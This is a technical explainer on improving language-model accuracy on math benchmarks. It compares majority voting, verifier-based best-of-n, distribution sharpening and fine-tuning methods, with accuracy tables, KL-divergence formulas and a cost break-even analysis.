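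As the number of sampled answers grows, the vote settles on the model's most probable answer. Komiyama and colleagues call this limit best-of-∞, although it selects by vote and uses no verifier. In one of their examples, a model answers 111 with probability 40 per cent, 1 with 25 per cent, 2 with 20 per cent and 702 with 15 per cent. A large enough vote will select 111, even though the model gives a different answer 60 per cent of the time. Voting accuracy in the limit is therefore the share of problems on which the model's most probable answer is correct. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, that share is 90.0 per cent on AIME 2025.

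On the remaining problems, extra votes lower the chance of a right answer. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) calls this "backfire" and finds it on most problems in a hard science benchmark when small models answer them. A benchmark's average accuracy can still rise if gains on other problems outweigh these losses.

### Scattered and shared errors

The right answer can win with less than half the votes if the other votes are split among several wrong answers. Wang and colleagues based their method on the conjecture that correct solutions agree on a final answer more often than incorrect ones do.

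The accuracy of a vote depends partly on how the wrong answers are spread. Suppose a model is right 30 per cent of the time and we take a vote over five answers. If all the wrong solutions give the same answer, the vote is right with probability 0.163. If they all give different answers, two right ones are enough to win, and the probability is 0.544 with ties broken at random. The gap widens with more draws. *From Discovery to Decision* (Li and Li, 2026) considers a model that is also right 30 per cent of the time, gives no usable answer 10 per cent of the time and is wrong otherwise. Over 16 draws, the vote is right 7.4 per cent of the time when there is a single possible wrong answer and 88.7 per cent when there are 32 equally likely ones. The chance that at least one of the 16 answers is right is the same in both cases.

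They also prove that merging wrong answers into fewer distinct ones can never help the vote. In a word-sorting experiment, they shuffled the input words differently for each call so that the model was less likely to repeat a mistake. The accuracy of a single answer barely changed, but the vote's accuracy rose by 21.1 percentage points.

Solutions to a mathematics problem often share errors because the same model generates them from the same text. If most solutions to Natalia's problem stop after working out May's sales, most votes go to 24. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match, using Qwen3 models of 8 and 32 billion parameters that can answer with or without long working from the same weights. On MATH-500, that chance was 0.51 with long working and 0.38 without it for the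 smaller model, and 0.49 and 0.30 for the larger.

Voting over eight answers instead of using one removed about a quarter of the errors on MATH-500, both for the reasoning models in the study and for the others. Accuracy rose less for the reasoning models, by 1.1 percentage points compared with 3.5, because they had fewer errors to correct. Their long working made the wrong answers more alike, which would seem to make voting less useful, but it also left fewer problems on which the model was usually wrong.

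### Choosing with a verifier

Best-of-n can return a right answer that appears only once, provided the verifier recognises it. Suppose the verifier accepts a right answer with probability $t$ and a wrong one with probability $f$, and the program returns a random answer from those it accepts. With $p = 0.6$, $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, each draw has three possible outcomes:

- The answer is right and the verifier accepts it: $pt = 0.54$.
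- The answer is wrong and the verifier accepts it: $(1-p)f = 0.04$.
- The verifier rejects the answer: $0.42$.

An accepted answer is therefore right with probability $0.54/0.58 = 0.931$, however many others the verifier accepts. The verifier accepts at least one of the five with probability $1 - 0.42^5 = 0.987$. Counting a batch with no accepted answer as a failure, best-of-5 is right with probability $0.931 \times 0.987 = 0.919$. Iyengar's general formula is

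$$\frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}\,\Big[1 - \big(1 - pt - (1-p)f\big)^n\Big]$$

As $n$ grows, the bracket approaches 1 and the accuracy approaches

$$\frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

With these figures the limit is 0.931. More samples can't raise it, because they add both right answers and wrong answers that pass the check. Pass@n, however, keeps rising towards 1.

| Chance that one answer is right | pass@5 | Vote, one shared wrong answer | Vote, every wrong answer different | Best-of-5, $t=0.9$, $f=0.1$ | Best-of-n limit, same verifier |
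|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.990 | 0.683 | 0.928 | 0.919 | 0.931 |
| 0.4 | 0.922 | 0.317 | 0.715 | 0.801 | 0.857 |
| 0.3 | 0.832 | 0.163 | 0.544 | 0.695 | 0.794 |
| 0.1 | 0.410 | 0.009 | 0.147 | 0.315 | 0.500 |

The verifier helps most when the right answer is rare or the wrong answers agree. At $p = 0.6$ with scattered errors, voting does slightly better than this verifier and needs no extra model.

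Learned verifiers can be much weaker than the one in the table. Iyengar analysed eight language models as judges of MATH-500 solutions. On average they accepted 93.1 per cent of right answers and 50.7 per cent of wrong ones. With those rates and $p = 0.6$, the limit falls from 0.931 to 0.734. Asking more judges didn't solve the problem, because judges share errors too. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight. Taking the majority of nine calls raised acceptance of right answers to 95.5 per cent and of wrong ones to 53.4 per cent, which lowers the limit very slightly.

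False acceptances matter more on hard problems. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) considers problems on which only one solution in $N$ passes the check. If the check accepts every right answer and a share $\epsilon$ of wrong ones, the share of passing solutions that are wrong is $(N-1)\,\epsilon/(1-\epsilon)$. If the check accepts 1 per cent of wrong answers, 7 per cent of passing solutions are wrong when one solution in eight passes, and 64 per cent are wrong when one in 64 passes. The same applies to preference pairs if the developer keeps sampling a hard problem until some solution passes.

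Many verifiers give each solution a score instead of a yes or no. Iyengar shows that the accuracy best-of-n approaches as n grows then depends only on the answers with the very highest scores. If 80 per cent of those are right, accuracy approaches 80 per cent. A score can do better than a yes-or-no judgement if its highest scores are reliable. On the same MATH-500 solutions, choosing by a score that combined several weak verifiers gave 86 per cent with four samples and 93 per cent with 64, against about 81 per cent when choosing by the judges' verdicts.

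### How far best-of-n moves from the model's own distribution

The answers that best-of-n returns follow a different distribution from the model's own, and the KL divergence used in the derivation of DPO measures how far apart the two are. Suppose no two answers have the same score, and rank the model's answers by score, so that $u$ runs from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere in that range, and the best of $n$ draws has density $nu^{n-1}$. If each individual answer is very unlikely, the divergence is

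$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\,\log\!\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

At $n = 8$ this is $2.08 - 0.875 = 1.20$ nats, so a typical answer returned by best-of-8 is about 3.3 times as likely as under the model alone.

Earlier papers used this formula as the exact divergence, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that it is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n can at most double the better output's probability, so the divergence never exceeds $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats for any $n$, while the formula grows without limit. In the running example, best-of-5 with an exact checker raises the chance of a right answer from 0.6 to 0.990. The divergence is 0.46 nats, while the formula gives 0.81.

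Preference optimisation aims at the exponential reweighting from the derivation of DPO. With rewards of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, this reweighting multiplies the odds of a right answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ on every problem. Best-of-n with an exact checker multiplies the odds by different amounts on different problems, because it can't raise the probability of any solution more than $n$-fold. When best-of-5 raises the probability of a right answer from 0.6 to 0.990, it multiplies the odds by 64, which corresponds to $\beta = 0.24$. On a problem that the model solves 1 per cent of the time, the same $\beta$ would give 39 per cent, but best-of-5 gives 4.9 per cent. In theory, preference optimisation therefore raises the probability of rare right answers much more, but such problems provide few training pairs, which may keep a trained model well below 39 per cent.

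When the verifier makes mistakes, the best-of-n limit above multiplies the odds by $t/f$, which is 9 in the example. Exponential reweighting with $\beta = 1/\log 9 \approx 0.46$ multiplies them by the same factor, so an unlimited number of samples with this verifier has the same effect as an ideal round of preference optimisation with that $\beta$.

Beirami and colleagues also compared the methods by win rate, the chance that an answer scores higher than one drawn from the original model, with ties counting as half. Best-of-n can win at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time, or 89 per cent at $n = 8$. In an example with three possible outputs, best-of-n and exponential reweighting produced visibly different distributions but had almost the same win rate at any given divergence. Win rate is based on the verifier's scores, so a higher win rate means higher accuracy only to the extent that the verifier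 is right.

### The gap between the vote and perfect selection

Perfect selection would reach pass@n, and on hard problems voting falls far short of it. In Li and Li's analysis of published samples from Llama 3 models, voting over 16 answers from the 70-billion-parameter model scored only 2.4 percentage points below perfect selection on GSM8K. On MATH, going from 16 to 1,024 answers raised that model's pass@n from 80.0 to 95.2 per cent, while voting stayed near 60. For the 8-billion-parameter model, Iyengar found that voting scored about 43 per cent where pass@n was 98. Lucky guesses account for some of that gap. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), the source of the samples, had already found that a reward model also levelled off well below pass@n.

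Voting and best-of-n selection with a learned verifier fail on different problems. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) sampled 32 answers to each of a set of GSM8K problems and kept the 472 problems with at least one right and one wrong answer. On the 331 problems where most answers were right, voting chose a right answer 99.7 per cent of the time and the verifier did so 92.7 per cent of the time. On the other 141, where voting is likely to fail, the verifier chose a right answer 38.3 per cent of the time. A selector that uses both the vote counts and the quality of the solutions might therefore do better than either method alone.

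*Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, November 2025) combines voting with best-of-n. Best-of-n picks the highest-scoring answer, so a single wrong answer with a very high score can spoil it. The combined method starts with $n$ scored solutions and draws thousands of small random subsets from them, with replacement. It takes the top-scoring answer from each subset, and the answer that wins the most subsets becomes the final one. A wrong answer with one very high score wins only the subsets that include it, so the subsets must be small. If each were as large as the original batch, the top scorer would appear in about 63 per cent of them and win the vote. A size of about $\sqrt n$ works well, and the resampling needs no further answers from the model.

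The method beat ordinary best-of-n in 25 of 30 combinations of benchmark, model and verifier. The table gives accuracy in per cent for $n = 128$ on three of them. Weighted best-of-n, an older method, adds up the scores of all the solutions that reach the same answer.

| Model and verifier | Benchmark | Best-of-n | Vote | Weighted best-of-n | Vote among winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, GRM | MATH500 | 64.0 | 66.4 | 67.5 | 70.0 |
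| Qwen2.5-3B, GRM | GSM8K | 81.0 | 80.4 | 81.3 | 82.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ArmoRM | MATH500 | 51.6 | 60.7 | 62.9 | 62.9 |

In the last row, the new method beats best-of-n by 11 points, but the older weighted method beats it by at least as much. The plain vote also beat best-of-n in five of the six MATH500 combinations, so best-of-n with an off-the-shelf reward model is a weak baseline.

In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (February 2026), Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues trained a reasoning model with 1.7 billion parameters to compare the candidates directly. It reads the problem and up to 16 solutions together, reasons about them and names the best. They trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for naming a correct solution. They used problems the model solved less than half the time, and at most half the solutions in each set were correct, so that following the majority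 would not be enough.

The test sets were AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, a student competition run by Harvard and MIT. Accuracy is in per cent, with eight candidates per problem:

| Model that wrote the answers | Benchmark | pass@1 | maj@8 | Trained selector | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | AIME 2024 | 45.4 | 63.3 | 65.0 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | AIME 2025 | 37.9 | 52.6 | 54.2 | 60.0 |
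| Qwen3-1.7B | HMMT 2025 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 36.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | 76.3 | 83.8 | 85.8 | 90.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 69.2 | 76.7 | 78.3 | 86.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | HMMT 2025 | 40.4 | 50.0 | 56.3 | 56.7 |

On AIME, the selector beat the vote by 2 points or less, which is less than one problem on a 30-problem exam. Its advantage was clearer on HMMT, where it raised the smallest model's accuracy by 11 points and the vote did not raise it at all. With the 8-billion-parameter model's answers on HMMT, the selector closed almost the whole gap to perfect selection. Without the extra training, the same 1.7-billion-parameter model was a worse selector than the vote on both AIME exams, so the ability to solve problems was not enough to make it good at judging solutions.

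A much lighter selector appeared in June 2026. Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, trained a small ranking program, built from decision trees, on five features of each candidate answer:

- the length of the answer in characters;
- its number of votes, relative to the leading answer;
- its distance in meaning from the average of all the answers;
- how far the least relevant step of its working strays from the rest;
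- how many intermediate stages its solutions have in common.

With answers from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the ranker beat the vote on MATH500 by 4.8 per cent at five samples, 5.1 per cent at 50 and 3.6 per cent at 99. These gains are relative, so a 5 per cent gain over a vote that scored 60 per cent would be 3 percentage points. The gains were larger on factual question answering, where closeness in meaning is a better clue to the right answer than it is for numbers. A ranker trained on those questions did much worse on MATH500, and a substantial gap to perfect selection remained on all the benchmarks.

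Simpler ways of improving the vote have mostly failed. Wang and colleagues found that weighting each vote by the model's own probability for the solution made almost no difference. Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting votes by confidence on eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations beat the plain vote after a statistical correction for the number of tests. When a weighted vote overturned the plain one, it was right 56.3 per cent of the time. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, a high probability for the final answer was associated with correct answers when long reasoning was off, but with wrong answers when it was on. Komiyama and colleagues compared selectors on five answers per problem from GPT-OSS-20B on AIME 2025. The vote scored 85.4 per cent, ahead of every reward model and language-model judge, while perfect selection would have scored 91.0.

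## Which gains more accuracy on the kind of problem used in training?

Fine-tuning usually gains more accuracy than voting on problems like those used in training, though often by only a few percentage points. A fair comparison tests the same model on the same problems with a single answer and with a vote, both before and after training. Pang and colleagues reported all four scores in 2024 for the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, which they trained for four rounds on GSM8K and, separately, for three rounds on MATH.

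In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) reported the same four scores for smaller and newer models trained with RLVR. They trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B on MATH, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on DeepScaleR, a set of competition problems. The votes below use 32 answers for Llama 2 and 16 for the other models, and accuracy is in per cent.

| Model | Test | One answer, before training | Vote, before training | One answer, after training | Vote, after training |
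|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | GSM8K | 55.6 | 70.7 | 81.6 | 88.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | MATH | 12.5 | 18.8 | 20.8 | 29.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MATH-500 | 58.3 | 66.3 | 66.9 | 72.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | MATH-500 | 38.2 | 49.3 | 51.5 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2024 | 29.5 | 37.8 | 40.9 | 46.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2025 | 27.6 | 30.0 | 32.2 | 37.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | HMMT 2025 | 9.4 | 12.2 | 16.6 | 20.0 |

In every row, one answer from the trained model is more accurate than a vote over the original model's answers, and a vote over the trained model's answers is the most accurate. Training beats voting by 10.9 points for Llama 2 on GSM8K and by 0.6 to 4.4 points in the other rows. On both AIME exams, the difference is less than one problem.

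The gains from training and voting largely add up. On GSM8K, training alone added 26.0 points and voting alone 15.1, while the two together added 33.1. The combined gain is smaller than the sum because training leaves fewer errors for voting to correct. Voting removed a similar share of the remaining errors after training (39 per cent) as before it (34 per cent). On MATH, the combined gain of 16.6 points was slightly more than the sum of the separate gains.

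Only some training methods beat voting. On GSM8K, voting with the original Llama 2 scored 70.7 per cent, compared with 63.5 for SFT on human solutions and 61.8 for plain DPO. On MATH, plain DPO gained nothing, and one round of training with Pang and colleagues' improved loss reached only 17.7 per cent, against 18.8 for voting. Further rounds put their model ahead, but each round added less. On GSM8K, the four rounds added 17.5, 4.9, 3.1 and 0.5 points, all from the same 7,500 problems.

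In Mittal and colleagues' results, voting came closest to matching training when the test was the easiest one, MATH-500. There, voting with the original Qwen2.5-3B gained 93 per cent as much accuracy as training did. For Qwen3-4B, the figure was 73 per cent on AIME 2024, 52 per cent on AIME 2025 and 39 per cent on HMMT. The exams are too small for the exact percentages to mean much, but a decline on harder tests is expected, since the most common answer to a hard problem is more often wrong.

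### Votes against several training methods

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, compared a vote over 50 answers with several training methods on six models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The training methods included GRPO and evolution strategies (ES), which tries random changes to the weights and moves towards those that score better. They also tested their own method, RandOpt, which makes 5,000 randomly altered copies of the model, keeps the 50 that do best on 200 training problems, and takes a vote with one answer from each. The table gives percentage accuracy on the 300 MATH-500 problems left after 200 were used for training.

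| Model | Untrained | Vote of 50 | GRPO | ES | ES, then vote of 50 | RandOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 19.8 | 29.2 | 33.7 | 30.5 | 41.3 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 43.2 | 50.0 | 54.1 | 54.1 | 60.7 | 59.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.6 | 60.8 | 64.6 | 61.9 | 67.7 | 68.7 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 60.6 | 61.5 | 63.5 | 69.9 | 62.0 | 73.7 |
| Olmo 3 7B base | 31.3 | 36.2 | 52.0 | 61.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 |
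| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.0 | 49.2 | 45.1 | 39.1 | 62.0 | 59.5 |

A single answer from the GRPO-trained model beat the untrained model's vote in five of these six rows, and in five of six on GSM8K. The exception in these rows is Llama 3.1 8B, which both GRPO and ES made worse. Voting after ES helped in five of the six rows.

RandOpt beat GRPO everywhere, but it used 50 answers to GRPO's one. It lost to ES followed by a vote, which also uses 50 answers, in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and test. Gan and Isola use RandOpt to argue that many better sets of weights lie close to those of a well-pretrained model, so almost any reasonable search will find some. They do not present it as a better method.

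They also trained a single model to achieve most of the vote's gain. They used the 50 selected copies to generate 25,000 solutions to 500 training problems, kept those for the harder problems and fine-tuned the original model on them. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy with one answer per problem rose from 58.8 to 74.9 per cent, compared with 76.4 per cent for the vote of the 50 copies.

Qwen2.5-3B appears in both studies with almost the same starting accuracy on MATH-500. Mittal and colleagues gained 8.0 points from 16 votes, while Gan and Isola gained 2.2 from 50. Differences in temperature, prompt or answer length, or the 200 missing problems, could each explain the gap between these voting results. That gap is larger than most of the gaps between voting and training, so a claim that training beats voting by 3 or 4 points depends heavily on how carefully the researchers set up the vote.

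### Sharpening the model's own preferences

Voting looks only at final answers. Distribution sharpening uses the probabilities that the model gives to whole solutions, and concentrates on the likely ones without any new information about which are correct. It raises each solution's probability to a power $\alpha$ greater than 1 and rescales:

$$p_\alpha(y\mid x) = \frac{p(y\mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} p(y'\mid x)^\alpha}$$

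In the made-up model of Natalia's clips, 33 per cent of draws start with May and stop at 24, 22 per cent start with May and go on to 72, 40.5 per cent start with April and reach 72, and 4.5 per cent start with April and answer 24. Setting $\alpha = 4$ raises the chance of 72 from 62.5 to 71 per cent, because the most likely complete solution is a correct one. Lowering the temperature to one quarter applies the same power to each choice separately. The model then starts with May, the more likely choice, more often, and the chance of 72 falls to 42 per cent.

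No program can add up the probabilities of every possible solution, so sharpening has to be approximated. Beam search keeps the few most probable partial solutions at each step and returns the most probable complete one it finds. Power sampling, which Karan and Du introduced in 2025, writes the solution in blocks and repeatedly rewrites parts of it. After each rewrite, it chooses between the old and new versions at random, favouring the more probable one. With enough rewrites, the results follow the sharpened distribution.

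Mittal and colleagues compared RLVR with beam search using four partial solutions and with power sampling at $\alpha = 4$. All figures are the percentage accuracy of a single returned answer.

| Model | Test | Ordinary sampling | Beam search | Power sampling | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | MATH-500 | 58.3 | 69.2 | 65.8 | 66.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | MATH-500 | 38.2 | 44.8 | 46.3 | 51.5 |
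| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2024 | 29.5 | 30.0 | 27.6 | 40.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2025 | 27.6 | 26.7 | 24.4 | 32.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | HMMT 2025 | 9.4 | 6.7 | 6.9 | 16.6 |

On MATH-500, sharpening came close to training, and beam search beat training for Qwen2.5-3B. On the harder exams, sharpening did worse than ordinary sampling, except that beam search did half a point better on AIME 2024.

The power sampling results may be too low. At $\alpha = 1$ the method should reproduce ordinary sampling, but Qwen2.5-3B scored 47.7 per cent on MATH-500 instead of 58.3, and Qwen3-4B scored 22.4 per cent on AIME 2024 instead of 29.5. Something in the implementation or its settings seems to lower accuracy even without sharpening.

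However, a later test supports the same conclusion. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran power sampling on three base models, which have had no training beyond pretraining, and also trained each model with GRPO on about 17,000 competition problems. On MATH-500, power sampling added 2.4 to 3.5 points and GRPO added about 13. On AIME 2024 and 2025, power sampling gave no consistent gain over ordinary sampling.

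They found two reasons. On MATH-500, Qwen3-4B solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once in eight runs with power sampling and 408 without it, so the method mainly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. On AIME, long solutions more often ended without a final answer (22.4 per cent of responses, up from 12.2) or in repetition (13.1 per cent, up from 6.7).

Mittal and colleagues also tested sharpening the model through training instead of search. They used the same reinforcement learning procedure but rewarded solutions for being probable under the original model, whether or not they were correct. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 19.6 per cent for Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 66.9 per cent with a reward for correct answers, and to 1.9 per cent for Llama 3.2 3B, compared with 51.5 per cent.

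A model trained on this reward learns to write very little, because every extra token multiplies a solution's probability by a number below 1. A solution of ten tokens at 90 per cent each has a probability of 35 per cent, while a careful solution of 300 tokens at 99 per cent each has a probability of 5 per cent.

With the length of the solutions fixed, the collapse mostly went away, and Qwen2.5-3B finished at 60.0 per cent. With variable lengths, it peaked at 63.5 per cent, 5 points above the untrained model, before collapsing. So likelihood carries some information about correctness, and beam search and power sampling benefit from it partly because they search too little to reach the degenerate short answers.

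### When a program can check the answer

Sampling has a decisive advantage on tasks where a program can check an answer without knowing the solution. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for Instruction Following and Math Reasoning* (Han and Zhang, 2025) used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can make 24 from 2, 5 and 7 with (5 + 7) × 2. A program can confirm that this uses each number once and equals 24.

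Han and Zhang fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on worked examples, and it solved 37 per cent of 1,000 puzzles. Adding 1,600 synthetic examples, made with help from GPT-4o, raised that to 38.4 per cent. Drawing ten answers from the fine-tuned model and returning one that passed a check raised it to 81.1 per cent. They used DPO and reinforcement learning only for instruction following, so on mathematics they didn't compare sampling with a checker against any training method stronger than supervised fine-tuning.

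Even so, the result would be hard to overturn, because another checked draw can never make the outcome worse. To match ten checked draws with a single answer, training would have to more than double this model's accuracy, and the user could then also draw ten answers from the trained model. Checked sampling still has a limit, because there are many puzzles this model almost never solves. If all the puzzles were equally hard, ten draws would have solved 99 per cent of them.

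Without an answer key, users can't check answers to GSM8K and MATH problems this way, so they must choose among samples by voting or with an imperfect verifier, and training again gains more accuracy.

### What the training gains consist of

Some training gains on benchmarks come from making the answer easier for the marking program to find. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on GSM8K problems in about 240 runs. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 31.2 per cent on GSM8K before this training. GRPO raised the score to 58.0, SFT to 54.4, DPO to 49.1 and SimPO, a variant of DPO with no reference model, to 38.7.

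The best and worst methods were therefore 19.3 points apart on GSM8K. On MATH, which was not in the training data, the same models scored between 26.5 and 27.0, a spread of 0.54 points. On three tests of general knowledge and common sense the spread was 0.47 points, and no model was more than 0.3 points from the untrained one. If one method had taught much better reasoning than another, some of the difference should have carried over to MATH. Li gives no MATH score for the untrained model, though, so it is unclear whether training improved MATH scores.

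Li marked the answers in two ways. Strict marking accepts an answer only in the expected format, and lenient marking looks for a number anywhere in the text. The difference can be enormous:

| Model | Method | Strict marking (%) | Lenient marking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | none | 10.7 | 62.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | SFT | 18.0 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | DPO | 16.5 | 42.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | SimPO | 6.9 | 40.6 |
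| Qwen2.5-7B | SFT | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DPO | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SimPO | 85.8 | 81.0 |

SFT raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score by 7 points under strict marking but lowered it by almost 19 under lenient marking. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO is the best method under strict marking and DPO is the best under lenient marking. Li also compared 20 variants of the DPO loss on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with five runs each. None was significantly better than plain DPO after correction for the number of tests, so the choice of variant matters much less than the choice of marking method.

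Gan and Isola tested the same Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with a different prompt and got much higher scores before any training: 58.8 per cent for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 79.8 per cent for the 3-billion one. Li's best training run gained 27 points but ended at 58.0 per cent, slightly below Gan and Isola's untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model. A better prompt could probably have produced most of that gain.

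Pang and colleagues' results are less open to this objection because their 26-point gain started from a fair baseline. Before their training, Llama 2 scored 55.6 per cent on GSM8K, close to the 56.8 per cent that its developers reported for the 70-billion-parameter model with eight worked examples in the prompt.

Gan and Isola examined the GSM8K problems that, under a strict checker, RandOpt got right and the untrained Qwen2.5-3B got wrong. On some of these, 19.0 per cent of all test problems, the untrained model had found the right number but put it in the wrong format. On the rest, 12.3 per cent of all test problems, its answer was wrong. Formatting therefore accounted for about three-fifths of RandOpt's apparent improvement, and they found that it also accounted for a large part of GRPO's.

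*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) compares Qwen2.5-Math-7B with models fine-tuned from it. The base model initially scored an average of 27 points lower. Wang and Heckel then trained all the models, including the fine-tuned ones, in two short stages of reinforcement learning. The first stage used a single problem with a known answer. In the second, each model answered each of the benchmark's questions 32 times and was rewarded for answers that agreed with the majority. After this training, the gap almost vanished.

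After brief practice, the Llama 3.2 3B base model's score on MATH-500 rose from 0.6 to 40.5 per cent, and its gap to a fine-tuned version shrank from 49.4 points to 5.8. The initial score was therefore a poor measure of the model's mathematical ability.

This practice teaches more than the answer format. It includes 300 steps of reinforcement learning on competition problems, so the "base" model in the final comparison is itself a fine-tuned model. When Wang and Heckel trained on half of MATH-500, scores on the two halves were nearly equal, which rules out the possibility that the models had merely learned the test questions. Their result is best read as evidence that a base model can close most of the gap with one known answer and its own votes.

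*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) supports that reading. It compares reinforcement learning using true answers with the same training using majority answers. Trained on MATH and tested on GSM8K and MATH-500, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 60.9 per cent before training, 73.1 with true answers and 72.8 with majority answers. Llama 3.2 3B scored 56.2, 60.4 and 59.1. Rewarding agreement worked far better than rewarding likelihood did for Mittal and colleagues, perhaps because a short, empty solution gains nothing from being short if its answer loses the vote.

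Some gains survived Wang and Heckel's practice. DeepSeek-R1-Distill kept its lead over the base model. It was fine-tuned on solutions from the much larger DeepSeek-R1, and the base model couldn't produce that stronger model's working by voting on its own answers.

Zhang and colleagues examined the source of the gain from reinforcement learning on a harder test, the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. GRPO raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. Nearly all the trained model's solutions began with the word "Alright", and forcing the untrained model to begin that way raised its accuracy to 13.2 per cent, about a third of GRPO's gain.

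They then let the untrained model write the solutions but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' top choices differed, which was about 4 per cent of the time. Accuracy reached 18.4 per cent, achieving 90 per cent of the gain from training. Substituting the untrained model's top choice at those points reached only 14.7 per cent, so the benefit came mostly from the trained model's choices and not from reduced randomness. The untrained model could evidently do most of the working, and training changed a few decisions about how to proceed. This method also kept the untrained model's greater variety of solutions, which matters when the user can draw many answers.

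## What does each method cost?

Whether fine-tuning or repeated sampling is cheaper depends mainly on how many questions the user has.

### The break-even point

Call the fixed cost of fine-tuning $F$. It includes sampling and grading answers to the training problems, the training runs (even the ones that fail) and testing the result. After that, the fine-tuned model answers each question once, at a price $c$. Sampling has little or no fixed cost, but each question takes $n$ answers. For $Q$ questions, fine-tuning costs $F + cQ$ and sampling costs $ncQ$. The two are equal when

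$$Q = \frac{F}{(n-1)\,c}$$

Suppose fine-tuning costs $93 in total, a figure the next section examines, and each answer costs 0.1 cents. A fine-tuned model that answers once saves 0.7 cents per question compared with a vote over eight answers, so it recovers the cost of fine-tuning after about 13,300 questions. Sampling would therefore be cheaper for a teacher with a few hundred problems, but not for a busy homework website.

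That estimate assumes that all answers are equally long and that sampling needs no verifier. If a fine-tuned answer costs $\lambda$ times as much as an ordinary one, and a verifier adds $v$ to the price of each sampled answer, the break-even point becomes

$$Q = \frac{F}{n(c+v) - \lambda c}$$

| Change to the example | Break-even number of questions |
|---|---|
| none | 13,300 |
| fine-tuned answers half as long | 12,400 |
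| fine-tuned answers twice as long | 15,500 |
| fine-tuned answers four times as long | 23,300 |
| fine-tuned answers eight or more times as long | never |
| verifier costs half as much as an answer | 8,500 |
| vote over three answers instead of eight | 46,500 |
| separate fine-tuning for each of five domains | 66,400 in total |

Fine-tuning can make answers longer or shorter. According to *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), DPO on a dataset that rewarded length made the model write longer answers, even when the prompt asked for a single letter. On a test of Hong Kong law, the 30-billion-parameter version's score fell from 89.3 to 77.4 per cent because 29 of its 84 responses did not start with the requested letter.

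Fine-tuning can shorten a model's answers. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) includes results for L1, a training method that controls the length of a model's working. With a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, L1 cut the average GSM8K answer from 2,533 to 1,607 tokens, and accuracy rose from 85.0 to 86.0 per cent. On AIME 2025, it cut the average answer from 16,348 to 2,762 tokens, but accuracy fell from 26.0 to 20.0 per cent.

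The training run may be the cheapest part of the fixed cost of fine-tuning. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) describes a project that sampled eight solutions to each of 7,473 GSM8K problems in its first round. At 0.1 cents each, those 59,784 solutions would cost about 60 dollars. The DPO run on the resulting 4,426 pairs took 2.25 hours, which would cost under 5 dollars on one graphics processor (GPU) rented at 2 dollars an hour.

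The project ran for five rounds, so sampling alone could cost 300 dollars if each round drew the same number of solutions. Pang and colleagues drew 30 solutions per problem in each of four rounds, or very roughly 800,000 in all. That would cost 800 dollars at the same price, but their 70-billion-parameter model would cost more per answer.

### What an extra answer buys

On recent models, the first few extra answers bring most of the gain from voting. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 models on MATH-500. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98 per cent with one answer per problem, 99.2 with three and 99.6 with fifteen. Going from one answer to three took about 170 extra answers for each additional problem solved, and going from three to fifteen took 3,000.

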